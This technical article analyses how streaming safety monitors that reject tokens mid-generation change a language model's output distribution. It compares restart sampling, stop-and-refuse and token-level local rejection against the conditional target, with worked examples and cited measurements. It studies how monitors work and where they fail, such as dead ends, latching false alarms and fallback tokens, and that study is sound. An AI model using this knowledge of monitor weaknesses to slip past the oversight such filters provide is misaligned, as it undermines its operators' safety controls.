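# What distribution a language model samples from when a safety filter rejects tokens mid-generation

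## How a model samples text and what a filter can do to it

A large language model writes by drawing small pieces of text, called tokens, one after another from a probability distribution. Companies that offer such models to the public often also run a safety filter, a second program that classifies the output and intervenes when the text looks harmful. Some filters check only the finished response, while others run as the model writes and can reject a token and have the model draw another. Rejecting tokens this way generally produces a different distribution of responses from the one we would get by removing the harmful responses and changing nothing else. To work out what that distribution is, we need to describe how the model samples and what the filter decides, and define the result we would have wanted.

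### Tokens and responses

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabulary size of many current models at more than 100,000 tokens. The prefix h is the part of the response written so far, and p(x|h) is the probability that the next token is x. These probabilities also depend on the user's prompt, but the notation omits it because it stays the same throughout. At each step, the model computes p(x|h) for every token in the vocabulary, and the system draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the prefix. The response is complete when the system draws the token that marks the end.

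The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(y) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁x₂) · … · p(end|x₁…xₙ)

This P is the base model, which has no filter. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example that is useful for checking formulas. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, each with probability 1/2 at every step, and a response is two tokens long. The four possible responses, AA, AB, BA and BB, therefore each have probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

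For P to be a proper distribution, the model must eventually stop. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) guarantees this by giving the end marker probability 1 once the text reaches a maximum length.

Computing P(y) for one response is easy, since it takes one multiplication per token. Summing P(y) over all responses with some property is usually infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 sequences of 500 tokens. Nearly every difficulty in this subject comes from such sums.

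### What the monitor decides

The monitor is the filter's decision rule, which either passes a piece of text or flags it. A full-response monitor runs once, on the finished text. For instance, OpenAI lets an application request harm scores along with a generated response and check them before showing the text. A prefix monitor runs after every token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as ends of one scale. It describes a monitor by the list of positions at which it runs, from every position at one end to only the last at the other. The paper's own system runs at the end of each sentence. A monitor that runs at every token can react soonest, but it often has to classify an incomplete thought. A full-response monitor has the full context but can act only after the whole text has been generated.

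Prefix monitors differ in what they score and how they turn scores into a flag. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a monitor trained for streamed text, HaloGuard, which computes at each token the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It raises a flag when a single token scores at least 0.975, or when two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The high threshold is meant to catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one text that drifts slowly into harm. Other monitors, such as the one in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), are trained to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are, so that they can flag the opening words of a bomb recipe before any instruction has appeared.

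Almost all analysis of these systems assumes that once the monitor flags a prefix, every continuation of that prefix counts as flagged too. Melcer and colleagues state this as a condition on the set of errors, that adding text never undoes one. They point out that the condition can fail, since a harmless word may begin with a profane one, and code that does not parse may parse after a few more characters. Deployed monitors tend to enforce the assumption. In HaloGuard the verdict is "latched", and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the classifiers guarding some of Anthropic's models, a single flag blocks everything after it.

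Latching increases false alarms, because one misfire at any point fails the whole response. Yu and colleagues tested WildGuard-7B, a classifier built for finished responses. On the finished responses in their StreamSafe test set, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) was 95.4%. When they ran it sentence by sentence on the same kind of text, it flagged 45% of the safe responses at least once. SentGuard is trained to reduce these false flags, and its rate of them averaged 7.4% across five test sets.

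Under this assumption, both kinds of monitor divide the possible responses into those that pass and those that don't. A prefix monitor passes a response if it flags none of the response's prefixes, including the full text. A full-response monitor passes a response if it doesn't flag the finished text. Passing is not the same as being harmless, since every monitor misses some harmful text and flags some harmless text.

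### What a system can do after a flag

The options differ mainly in how much text they discard. Local rejection, the smallest intervention, discards only the flagged token and draws again from p(x|h). A system can also delete a longer stretch, such as the last sentence, and resume from there. Restart sampling discards the entire response and starts over. Stop-and-refuse ends the response at the first flag and replaces it with a refusal.

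Large providers document the last of these. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a response that triggers a streaming classifier ends with the stop reason "refusal". OpenAI's *chat streaming* reference lists a comparable code, "content_filter", for responses in which the system omitted content because of a filter flag. Because a refusal can arrive after part of the answer is already on the screen, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text.

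Mixed forms also exist. A developer can send the refused request to a second model, which starts over or, in some cases covered by Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, continues from where the first model stopped. Lenin and colleagues mention replacing the rest of a response with a safe completion, and the guard in *PGuard* (2026) lets an application use flags to steer the generation. Like local rejection, continuing from the first model's text keeps the prefix that led up to the flag.

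A filter's options are limited by what the reader has already seen. A system cannot restart a response unnoticed after showing half of it. Kavumba and colleagues explain that an operator using a full-response monitor must either hold the text back until the check is done or accept a period in which harmful text is visible. SentGuard compromises by using a buffer that releases each sentence only after the monitor has passed it, while the model is already writing the next one. Such a buffer lets the system redraw a token or a sentence, but restarting from the beginning would require holding back the whole response. Local rejection is appealing partly because it needs hardly any delay.

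### The target distribution

Suppose an operator wants the base model's behaviour with the failing responses removed and nothing else disturbed. Let V0 be the probability that a response from the base model passes, that is, the sum of P(y) over all passing y, and assume it is not zero. The target distribution is then

P*(y) = P(y)/V0 if y passes, and P*(y) = 0 if it does not.

This is the ordinary conditional distribution of the base model's response, given that the response passes. The probability of every passing response is multiplied by 1/V0, so if one was three times as likely as another before filtering, it is still three times as likely afterwards. No other distribution on the passing responses preserves all these ratios, because the ratios determine the probabilities up to a common factor, and the probabilities must sum to one. Lipkin and colleagues say that preserving relative probabilities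 is what distinguishes proper conditioning from other ways of enforcing a constraint.

If the monitor flags AA in the example with A and B, V0 is 3/4 and the target gives probability 1/3 to each of the other three responses. The last column below shows a different way to remove AA, which moves all of its probability to AB.

| Response | Base model P | Target P* | All of AA's share to AB |
|---|---|---|---|
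| AA (flagged) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Two measures of distance are commonly used to compare such columns. One is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Between P and P* in the table it is 1/4, because the event "the response is AA" has probability 1/4 under one and 0 under the other, and no event has a larger gap. For any monitor, the distance between the base model and the target is 1 − V0, because the largest gap is for the event that the response fails, which has probability 1 − V0 under the base model and 0 under the target.

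The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average of log ratios. For two distributions R and P,

KL(R‖P) = Σ R(y) · log( R(y)/P(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses to which R gives positive probability. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. In the table each response under P* is 4/3 as likely as under P, so KL(P*‖P) = log(4/3), about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The order of the two matters. KL(P‖P*) is infinite here, because P sometimes produces AA and P* never does.

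The two measures can differ greatly for rare events. If one distribution produces a certain response once in 10,000 draws and another produces it once in 100, and the relative probabilities of all other responses are the same in both, the total variation distance between them is only about 0.01, even though the second produces the response a hundred times as often. A small total variation distance therefore provides little reassurance when the rare response is dangerous.

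KL divergence also gives a precise sense in which the target is the mildest possible filter. Take any distribution R that produces only passing responses. For those responses P(y) = V0 · P*(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

KL(R‖P) = Σ R(y) · log( R(y) / (V0 · P*(y)) ) = KL(R‖P*) − log V0.

The second term does not depend on R, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when R equals P*. So among all distributions that never produce a failing response, only the target reaches the minimum KL divergence from the base model, −log V0. Total variation distance does not distinguish the target in this way. The last column of the table, which is the distribution local rejection samples from in this example, is also exactly 1/4 away from the base model, since it too moves a quarter of the probability. Its KL divergence from P is ½ · log 2, about 0.35, against 0.29 for the target.

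Being closest to the base model is a mathematical property, and it doesn't settle whether a safety filter should aim for it. It is still hard to do without as a reference point.

### Restarting and refusing

Restart sampling, which most of the literature calls rejection sampling, draws exactly from the target. The proof is short. Each attempt produces a particular passing response y with probability P(y), and it fails with probability 1 − V0. For y to be the final output after k failures, k attempts must fail and the next must produce y, which has probability (1 − V0)^k · P(y). Summing over all k from zero upwards gives a geometric series:

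P(y) · [1 + (1 − V0) + (1 − V0)² + …] = P(y)/V0 = P*(y).

The number of attempts follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/V0. The argument holds for any model and monitor, provided the attempts are independent and the verdict depends only on the text. With a prefix monitor, the system can abandon an attempt at the first flag. This saves tokens and changes nothing else, because under the flagged-prefix assumption that attempt would have failed anyway.

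Stop-and-refuse is restart sampling with a limit of one attempt. A passing response y appears with probability P(y), exactly as it would without a filter, and a refusal appears with the remaining probability 1 − V0. The share of y among completed responses is P(y)/V0, so completed responses follow the target distribution here too. In the example, AB, BA and BB each keep their probability of 1/4, and the user sees a refusal the other quarter of the time. Restarting would raise each of the three to 1/3. A system that allows k attempts before refusing gives each passing response the probability P*(y) · [1 − (1 − V0)^k], so k changes how often the system refuses but not the distribution of completed responses. Fragments that precede a refusal are outside the target distribution, so a reader who keeps them no longer has an exact sample.

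Restart sampling can need many attempts to produce a long response. Melcer and colleagues calculate how many for a monitor that has the same chance p of raising a flag at each token. A response of d tokens passes with probability (1 − p)^d, so restart sampling needs 1/(1 − p)^d attempts on average. With a 1% chance per token and 500 tokens, the probability of passing, V0, is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, which means about 152 attempts. Abandoning each attempt at its first flag reduces the expected number of generated tokens from about 76,000 to about 15,000, still thirty times the length of the response. At 1,000 tokens, the expected number of attempts is around 23,000. A system that allows only ten attempts at a 500-token response would refuse about 94% of the time.

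These numbers are realistic for some tasks and far off for others. When the text must obey a formal grammar, Parys and colleagues report that often fewer than 1% of attempts succeed, and *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the method intractably slow when the base model puts most of its probability outside the grammar. Safety monitors, by contrast, flag very little ordinary traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitor on production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries. If every response had been 500 tokens long, that would be about one flag per million tokens.

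V0 depends on the prompt, however, so an average over all traffic hides large differences. A request for a recipe almost always passes. Few prompts lead to a flag, but Anthropic warns developers that resending one that does to the same model usually brings another refusal. Part of the reason may be that the classifier reacts to the prompt itself, in which case new draws would not help. Otherwise, V0 is low for those prompts, and restart sampling, which adds almost no computation on most requests, adds a lot on the flagged ones.

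## What redrawing one token at a time samples from

Local rejection keeps the prefix and redraws a flagged token until the monitor allows the new one. The resulting distribution over whole responses, Q, generally differs from the target distribution. It tends to give too much probability to responses that start the way flagged responses start.

### A single token

After a prefix h, the monitor allows some next tokens and flags the others. The allowed mass A(h) is the total probability the base model gives to the allowed ones, so each draw fails with probability 1 − A(h). The geometric series from restart sampling, applied to one token instead of a whole response, then gives an allowed token x the probability

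p(x|h) / A(h).

The average number of draws is 1/A(h).

A system can get the same probabilities without redrawing by setting the probability of every flagged token to zero and dividing the rest by A(h). Researchers call this masking, and it is the standard way to make a model's output follow a formal grammar, such as that of JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data. The two procedures differ only in how much computation they need. Masking has to check every token in the vocabulary, which is practical for a grammar checker but rarely for a neural safety classifier, while redrawing checks only the tokens the system draws.

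Most of the evidence on Q comes from research on constrained decoding with grammars. The formulas apply to any monitor, as long as the system never reaches a prefix h where A(h) is zero, because redrawing would then go on forever.

Local rejection is exact for the next token alone, since p(x|h)/A(h) is the conditional distribution of the next token given that the monitor allows it. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that no other distribution on the allowed tokens has a smaller KL divergence from p(x|h), and that this minimum is log(1/A(h)). The error arises because an allowed token can still make a later flag very likely.

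### The whole response

The probability of a passing response under local rejection is the product of its steps:

Q(y) = P(y) / ∏ A(h),

where the product runs over all the prefixes at which the system drew a token of y, starting with the empty one. The target is P*(y) = P(y)/V0, so

Q(y) / P*(y) = V0 / ∏ A(h).

V0 is the same for every response, but the product is not. The more probability the monitor removed along the way to y, the smaller the product and the larger Q(y) is compared with P*(y). Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, write the same fact as a comparison between two passing responses y and z:

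Q(y)/Q(z) = P(y)/P(z) · (∏ A along z) / (∏ A along y).

The target distribution has only the first factor. The second appears because local rejection gives a flagged token's probability to the other allowed tokens after the same prefix, while the target spreads it over all passing responses in proportion to their original probability. The product of allowed masses can be used as an importance weight to correct the samples afterwards.

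Substituting the two formulas into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P*‖Q) = Σ P*(y) · log( P*(y)/Q(y) ) = E[ log( ∏ A(h) / V0 ) ],

where the average E is over responses y drawn from P*. It is zero only if the product equals V0 for every passing response.

Reddy and colleagues derive a related identity for the distance from the base model, KL(Q‖P), which equals the average, over responses drawn from Q, of the sum of log(1/A(h)) along the response. Local rejection adds as little divergence as possible at each step, but the total is usually not the minimum. The smallest possible total for a filter that never produces a failing response is −log V0, and local rejection exceeds it by exactly KL(Q‖P*).

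### Two letters and a function name

In the two-letter example from Melcer and colleagues, all four responses are equally likely and the monitor flags only AA. It flags neither first letter, so the allowed mass there is 1. After an A, it flags a second A, so the allowed mass is 1/2. Q(AB) is therefore (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, while Q(BA) and Q(BB) stay at 1/4. The target P* assigns 1/3 to each of these three responses. The total variation distance between Q and P* is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and KL(P*‖Q) is about 0.057.

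Now suppose the base model writes B after A with probability only 0.0001. The monitor still allows every first letter, so half of all responses still start with A. B is the only letter allowed after A, so AB still gets probability 1/2. Its target probability is 0.00005/0.50005, or about 0.0001, so local rejection produces AB about 5,000 times too often.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the effect builds up over several steps. The model writes five binary digits, with all strings equally likely, and a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros only. Seventeen strings pass, so the target gives 00000 a probability of 1/17. Local rejection gives it 1/2. After an initial 0, the allowed mass is 1/2 at each of the four later digits, so the product of these masses is 1/16, although no single step removes more than half of the probability.

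Li and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model that completes program code. The program needed the rank of a matrix, but its version of the PyTorch library had renamed the function `matrix_rank` to `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model gave the old name a probability of 57.44%, the correct new name 19.21%, and an unrelated function, `matrix_power`, 0.20%. A checker flagged names that do not exist, but it allowed "matrix", which can begin a valid name and which the model wrote with probability 60.46%. After "matrix_", the checker flagged "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability, and redrawing moved most of that to "power". The unrelated function ended up at 57.70% and the correct one at 20.12%. Under the target, the correct name would have stayed 96 times as likely as the unrelated one.

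### When local rejection is exact

To compare the two distributions one step at a time, we need the future pass probability V(h), the chance that the base model, continuing from h without a filter, ends with a response that passes. Write hx for the prefix h followed by the token x. By Bayes' rule, the target's next-token probability is

P*(x|h) = p(x|h) · V(hx) / V(h),

while local rejection uses p(x|h)/A(h). The two agree for every allowed token exactly when V(hx) has the same value for all of them. If that value is c, then V(h), which is the sum of p(x|h) · V(hx) over allowed tokens, equals c · A(h), and the target's formula reduces to p(x|h)/A(h). If V(hx) varies, no single constant can make the formulas match.

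Local rejection therefore samples from the target if and only if, at every prefix h it can reach, V(hx) is the same for all allowed tokens x of positive probability. This condition makes the next-token probabilities match the target's at every step, so their products, the response probabilities, match too. Conversely, if the two distributions over responses are equal, their next-token probabilities must be equal at every prefix they reach. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) both prove the condition for a single step. Multiplying each allowed token's probability by V(hx) and renormalising would make every step match the target, but computing V exactly is usually infeasible.

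Nie and colleagues also express the error of one step in terms of V. This error is the KL divergence from the target's next-token distribution to local rejection's, which equals the average of log( V(hx) · A(h)/V(h) ) over tokens drawn from the target. Adding these log terms along a response cancels every V except the first, V0, and the last, which is 1 because the response passes. The sum is therefore log( ∏ A(h)/V0 ), the quantity in the identity for whole responses.

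The condition can hold even when flags are frequent. In the earlier calculation for restart sampling, every token had a 1% chance of raising a flag, whatever came before it. If all responses are also 500 tokens long, V depends only on how many tokens remain, so it is the same for every allowed next token. Local rejection is therefore exact, and it draws about 505 tokens per response, compared with about 15,000 for restarting.

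The condition is much harder to meet when responses vary in length. Suppose a response could end at h and pass. The end marker then has a V of 1, so the condition requires every other allowed token to have a V of 1 too, which means that no later text could ever raise a flag. This is almost never true for ordinary prose and a monitor that can still react. At such a prefix, the target ends the response with probability p(end|h)/V(h), and local rejection ends it with probability p(end|h)/A(h). Since V(h) cannot exceed A(h), local rejection is never more likely than the target to stop there, and it is less likely to stop when the condition fails.

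How much this matters depends on how widely V varies. Let Γ be the largest V(hx) among the allowed tokens divided by the smallest. Alpay and Senturk prove that the KL divergence of local rejection's next-token distribution from the target's is at most log Γ, and that the total variation distance is at most √(½ log Γ). The second bound is useful only when Γ is below about 7.4, since above that it exceeds 1, the maximum total variation distance. In their example, one of the two possible first tokens leads to a passing response with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.01, so Γ is 10. Local rejection picks the worse token 40% of the time, but its probability under the target is only 6.25%, so the total variation distance is about 0.34.

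### Why speculative decoding keeps the error

Speculative decoding, which many systems use to speed up a large model, does not by itself remove the distortion from redrawing one token at a time. Its users often call it lossless because it leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged.

A small draft model first proposes several tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. Let s(x) be the draft model's probability for a proposed token and p(x) the large model's. The system accepts the token with probability p(x)/s(x), or always if that ratio is above 1. After a rejection it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − s(x)). The chance of a rejection equals the sum of these differences, so a token x appears with total probability

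min(s(x), p(x)) + max(0, p(x) − s(x)) = p(x).

The draft model affects the speed but not the result.

When there is a mask, the system applies it to both models and renormalises before running the same test. p(x|h)/A(h) now takes the place of p(x), so speculative decoding reproduces it exactly, and whole responses follow Q. Nie and colleagues proved this and checked it in 33 combinations of model and grammar from four model families. Sampled responses were always within a total variation distance of 0.007 of Q. They estimated that speculative decoding made generation 4.8 times as fast and left the distance to the target unchanged. Removing that distance would require running the acceptance test against the target's next-token probabilities, which again requires V.

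### Measured distances

Measuring how far Q is from P* requires knowing P*, so researchers use sets of responses small or regular enough that they can calculate P* exactly.

Melcer and colleagues simulated a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They drew 10,000 responses for each of several sets of flagged responses and computed the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the target. The divergence was 0.0014 with nothing flagged, which is sampling noise, and 0.0075 with AAA flagged. Flagging AAA and CCC raised it to 0.0155, while flagging AAA and AAC raised it to 0.0429, even though 25 of the 27 possible responses pass in both cases. The second pair produces a larger divergence because AAA and AAC share the prefix AA, so AAB receives the probability of both.

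The largest value, 0.38, came from flagging everything that starts with A except AAC. Local rejection then produces AAC about a third of the time, where the target would produce it once in nineteen. When only AAA and BAA passed, the divergence was zero, since a first letter A and a first letter B were equally likely to lead to a passing response. (In this simulation the system backed up whenever it had no allowed letter left.)

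Nie and colleagues measured the distance for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Their best-known figure, a total variation distance of 0.996, comes from the 988 balanced strings of brackets that are at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. Without a mask, the model produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts. When they repeated the calculation with a prompt that asked for brackets, more than 99.9999999% of the target's probability was on the empty string. The target therefore almost always produces an empty string, while local rejection produces brackets, so anyone who wanted brackets would prefer local rejection despite the large distance.

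In its comparison of correction methods, the paper also reports a distance of 0.418 for the same bracket strings, using a toy language model instead of Qwen3-8B as the base model. The distance averaged 0.319 over ten random versions of the toy model. In the 0.418 case, local rejection produced strings averaging 5.85 characters, against 2.77 under the target, which is consistent with local rejection's tendency to continue for too long.

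Nie and colleagues' results on five small JSON formats are more informative about practical use. They computed both distributions exactly from Qwen3-8B's probabilities, so the results have no sampling noise.

| JSON format | Valid strings | Total variation distance | Example of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" has 27% under Q and 8% under P* |
| Type and value | 4 | 0.421 | type "b" has 43.8% under Q and 1.7% under P* |
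| Action and target | 18 | 0.174 | smaller shifts across several fields |
| Method and path | 24 | 0.681 | the most likely string is GET/api/v1 under Q and GET/metrics/v1 under P* |
| Flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | "true" with code 000 has 12.1% under Q and 1.0% under P* |

A program that reads the status field would encounter errors more than three times as often as it would under the target, even though the JSON is valid. Across three wordings of the prompt, tried on the first four formats, the distance averaged 0.405 and was never less than 0.119.

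A simple rule can also produce a large distance. In another test, the model writes 30 binary digits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, and the rule permits at most fifteen ones. Local rejection starts with a 1 in 70% of cases because the rule forbids nothing at the first digit. Under the target distribution, only 48% of strings start with a 1, because a string that does can contain only fourteen more. The distance between the two distributions over whole strings is 0.909.

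On ordinary requests, nearly every response passes the safety monitor, so Q is usually close to P*. Both distributions give each passing response at least its base-model probability P(y), because A(h) and V0 are never above 1. These base-model probabilities sum to V0, so the total variation distance between Q and P* is at most 1 − V0. If 0.05% of responses would raise a flag, roughly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues observed across all queries, the distance averages at most 0.0005 across requests. This does not make local rejection safe on the few requests that do raise flags, where V0 can be low and the distance large.

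### Whether task accuracy suffers

A user who wants one correct answer may not care whether the ratios between responses are right, and the bracket strings show that Q can be the more useful distribution. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection with a proof that, if the correct answer passes, its probability under masking is P(y)/∏ A(h), which is never less than P(y).

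The researchers tested this with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, holding the prompt and the expected output format fixed. Masking matched or improved accuracy in these comparisons. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks based on knowledge about the answer. In one task the model joins the last letters of four names, so the mask permitted only four-letter answers. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 60.7% to 66.1% when the researchers applied this mask only to its final answer, not to its reasoning.

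The proof treats the reasoning as fixed, and the paper calls the effect indeterminate when a mask also restricts the reasoning. The proof also compares masking only with the unfiltered model, whose invalid answers count as wrong, and not with the target. The target gives the correct answer a probability of P(y)/V0, which is also never less than P(y). Local rejection does better than the target if the product of allowed masses along the correct answer is smaller than V0, and worse if it is larger.

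Two other studies from 2026 also compare masking with no masking, and they disagree about how much harm masking does. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four output formats. Asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. There was a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them it appeared even without masking. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format in the prompt. But one of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59.4 points on mathematics when masking forced its output into the XML format.

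Reddy and colleagues found a much larger effect of masking on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. Masking with the same prompt lowered them by another 9 to 28 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's score, for example, fell from 70.8% to 47.6%.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the formats leave different amounts of room for reasoning. In the example that Reddy and colleagues print, the JSON object holds only the final answer, so the masked model has to answer immediately, while the unmasked one can reason first. Lee and colleagues had the models produce their reasoning and the required structure in the same output. If this is right, much of the larger loss comes from the constraint, and sampling exactly from P* would not recover that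 part, because P* also excludes every response that puts reasoning before the JSON.

Experiments that keep the constraint fixed and move the samples from Q towards P* are better evidence about the distortion. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, did this with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends several partial responses in parallel and reweights them to approximate the target. On 500 questions that a model had to translate into database queries, the model got 59.8% right with plain masking. Using eight parallel responses raised this to 67.2%, and adding a better way of proposing tokens raised it to 69.1%. Better proposals also added about two points on a function-calling task. Part of that gain came from finishing within the length limit, since masking alone sometimes reached the limit with an invalid response.

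Li and colleagues corrected the distortion by letting the system revise earlier tokens. On two general programming benchmarks, this improved accuracy by at most 7.84% and 6.42% relative to masking. They also built a test around functions that TensorFlow had given longer names, much like the matrix example. The relative improvement reached 361% on that test and 39% on real GitHub code that used such functions. The distortion does the most harm when the checker forbids what the model was most likely to write and the good alternative starts differently. A safety monitor often creates this situation, since a refusal or a harmless answer rarely starts like the harmful one.

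## Prefixes from which almost nothing passes

A model that has begun a harmful answer may have no acceptable way to continue if acceptable answers start differently. A dead end is a prefix that has passed every check so far but has no passing continuation, so V(h) is zero. At a near dead end, passing continuations exist, but the base model gives them very little probability. Local rejection can reach both kinds of prefix because the monitor checks only the text so far and the system keeps every prefix that has passed.

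### Stuck in the middle of a word

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) gave a model the prompt "The Fed says" and masked every token that would make a word longer than five letters. One response reached "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The token "mortg" has five letters, so it passed. The base model would almost always continue with "age", but the rule now permits only tokens that end the word, such as a space or a full stop.

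Lipkin and colleagues discuss both "mortg" and "north". After "north", the rule forbids "ern" and "east", but this does little harm because a space is also a likely next token. The monitor accepts both prefixes, even though after "mortg" the rule forbids almost everything the model is likely to write next.

Two other responses show how a model can get out of such a prefix. One split "inflation" into "infl-" and "ation", which are both short enough. Another reached "12 more meet" and continued with an ellipsis and "(read more)", like a preview on a web page. Stopping right after "mortg" would also satisfy the rule, so that prefix is only a near dead end, not an exact one. Most safety monitors that only forbid content also create near dead ends rather than exact ones, because the model can stop whenever the text so far passes and ending it doesn't change the verdict. However, the model rarely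 gives much probability to stopping mid-sentence. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, which can remove the few ways out and make a near dead end exact.

Grammar checkers can avoid exact dead ends. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a prefix completable if some continuation satisfies the rule, and describes constrained decoding as keeping every prefix completable. A parser can often check whether a prefix is completable, but a neural safety classifier only scores the text it is given. Even a perfect completability check does not prevent near dead ends because, as *GrammarRL* (2026) points out, it ignores how probable the valid continuations are.

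### A string the model would almost never write

Park and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using the earlier rule for five binary digits, under which 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0. Unlike before, the strings are not equally likely, because the prompt asks for a binary string that ends with a 1. In their illustration, the model gives each 0 in 00000 a probability of 0.45, then ends the string with a probability of only 10⁻⁸.

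The base model therefore writes exactly 00000 with probability 0.45⁵ · 10⁻⁸, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the permitted strings starting with 1 had a combined probability of 1%, the target distribution would produce 00000 about twice in 100 million responses. Local rejection produces it about half the time, because it draws the first digit with roughly equal probabilities and 00000 is the only permitted string that starts with 0.

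When Park and colleagues ran Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct without constraints, about 90% of its strings ended with a 1, as the prompt asked. With masking, only 30% did. They explain that masking treats every non-zero future pass probability V as if it were 1. A monitor that checks only the text so far is cruder, because it can treat even a V of zero as 1.

### Why the warning comes late

The allowed mass A(h) does eventually reveal the problem. Lipkin and colleagues recommend it as a way to detect dead ends, since a very low value means that only a few improbable tokens can continue the text. A system that redraws tokens can estimate it from the number of rejections, since many in a row suggest a low value. In the binary example, though, it drops sharply only at the end:

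| Prefix | Allowed mass A(h) | Future pass probability V(h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 00 | 0.45 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 000 | 0.45 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0000 | 0.45 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 00000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

The first digit was the decisive choice. At that point the monitor allowed both 0 and 1, and A(h) was about 0.9. Since V(h) cannot exceed A(h), a low A(h) proves that continuations of the prefix are unlikely to pass. But A(h) covers only the next token, so V(h) can be low even when A(h) is high.

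In the mortgage example, A(h) drops only after "mortg", even though "30-yr fixed" had already made "mortgage" the obvious next word. Lew and colleagues describe a correction based on the allowed mass as "hindsight". This correction can lower the weight of a bad prefix relative to other partial responses, or trigger backtracking, but redrawing the next token cannot undo the earlier choice.

Redrawing also becomes very slow. After 00000, a system would need 100 million draws on average to get the end marker. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by never redrawing a rejected token, which limits the number of checks to the size of the vocabulary. Most systems that call a neural monitor for each candidate would have to stop much earlier.

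### When the monitor flags every candidate

A system that stops looking for an acceptable token can still emit a flagged one, usually the one with the best score. The filter in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does this. A small classifier estimates V(h), defined here as the chance that a separate language model will judge the finished response safe. The filter accepts a token if the estimate is at least a threshold c. It draws up to 40 candidates, and if all of them fail, it emits the one with the highest estimate.

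If its values of V were exact, such a filter would always have at least one acceptable token after an accepted prefix. V(h) is the average of V(hx) over next tokens drawn from the base model, so some token must have a V(hx) at least as high as V(h), which is at least c because the filter accepted h. The fallback is therefore needed only when V0 is below c, when the estimates are wrong, or when the acceptable tokens are too improbable to appear in 40 draws.

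Einbinder and colleagues measured how often all candidates failed and the filter used a fallback token, on three sets of prompts. The fallback rate was below 10% in every setting except the strictest one on HH-RLHF, a set of prompts from Anthropic, where it was about 70%. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 did not change that rate. If the allowed mass had been 1% at those prefixes, the chance that all candidates fail would have dropped from 90% to 45%, so the allowed mass was probably far below 1% at most of them. About 95% of the responses in this setting were still judged harmless, compared with 84% without the filter. This is possible because the filter does not latch, whereas a latched monitor would fail every response that contains a fallback token.

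Other systems delete text and try again. In one method tested in *CARE* (2025), the system clears a buffer of recent tokens when a guard model finds harmful content in it. It then samples replacements from the ten most likely tokens, after adjusting their scores with the guard's ratings, so the new text does not follow the base model's probabilities either. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides the response into claims and retries any that fail its check. The guarantee that every claim passes depends on setting a strictness parameter to 1, which enforces the check on every claim. At 0, the method reduces to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

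Deleting a flagged sentence and redrawing it from the base model is local rejection applied to sentences instead of tokens, so the system still ignores how a sentence affects the chance that later ones pass the filter. Dead ends still occur, but less often, because a bad start and its flagged ending often fall in the same sentence.

Cutting the text off is simpler. When Yu and colleagues had SentGuard stop responses at the first unsafe sentence, it had processed an average of 5% to 27% of the tokens, depending on the test set, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per response. Unless the system gives a refusal instead, the reader gets a fragment that may have passed every check but that the base model would hardly ever have produced as a complete response.

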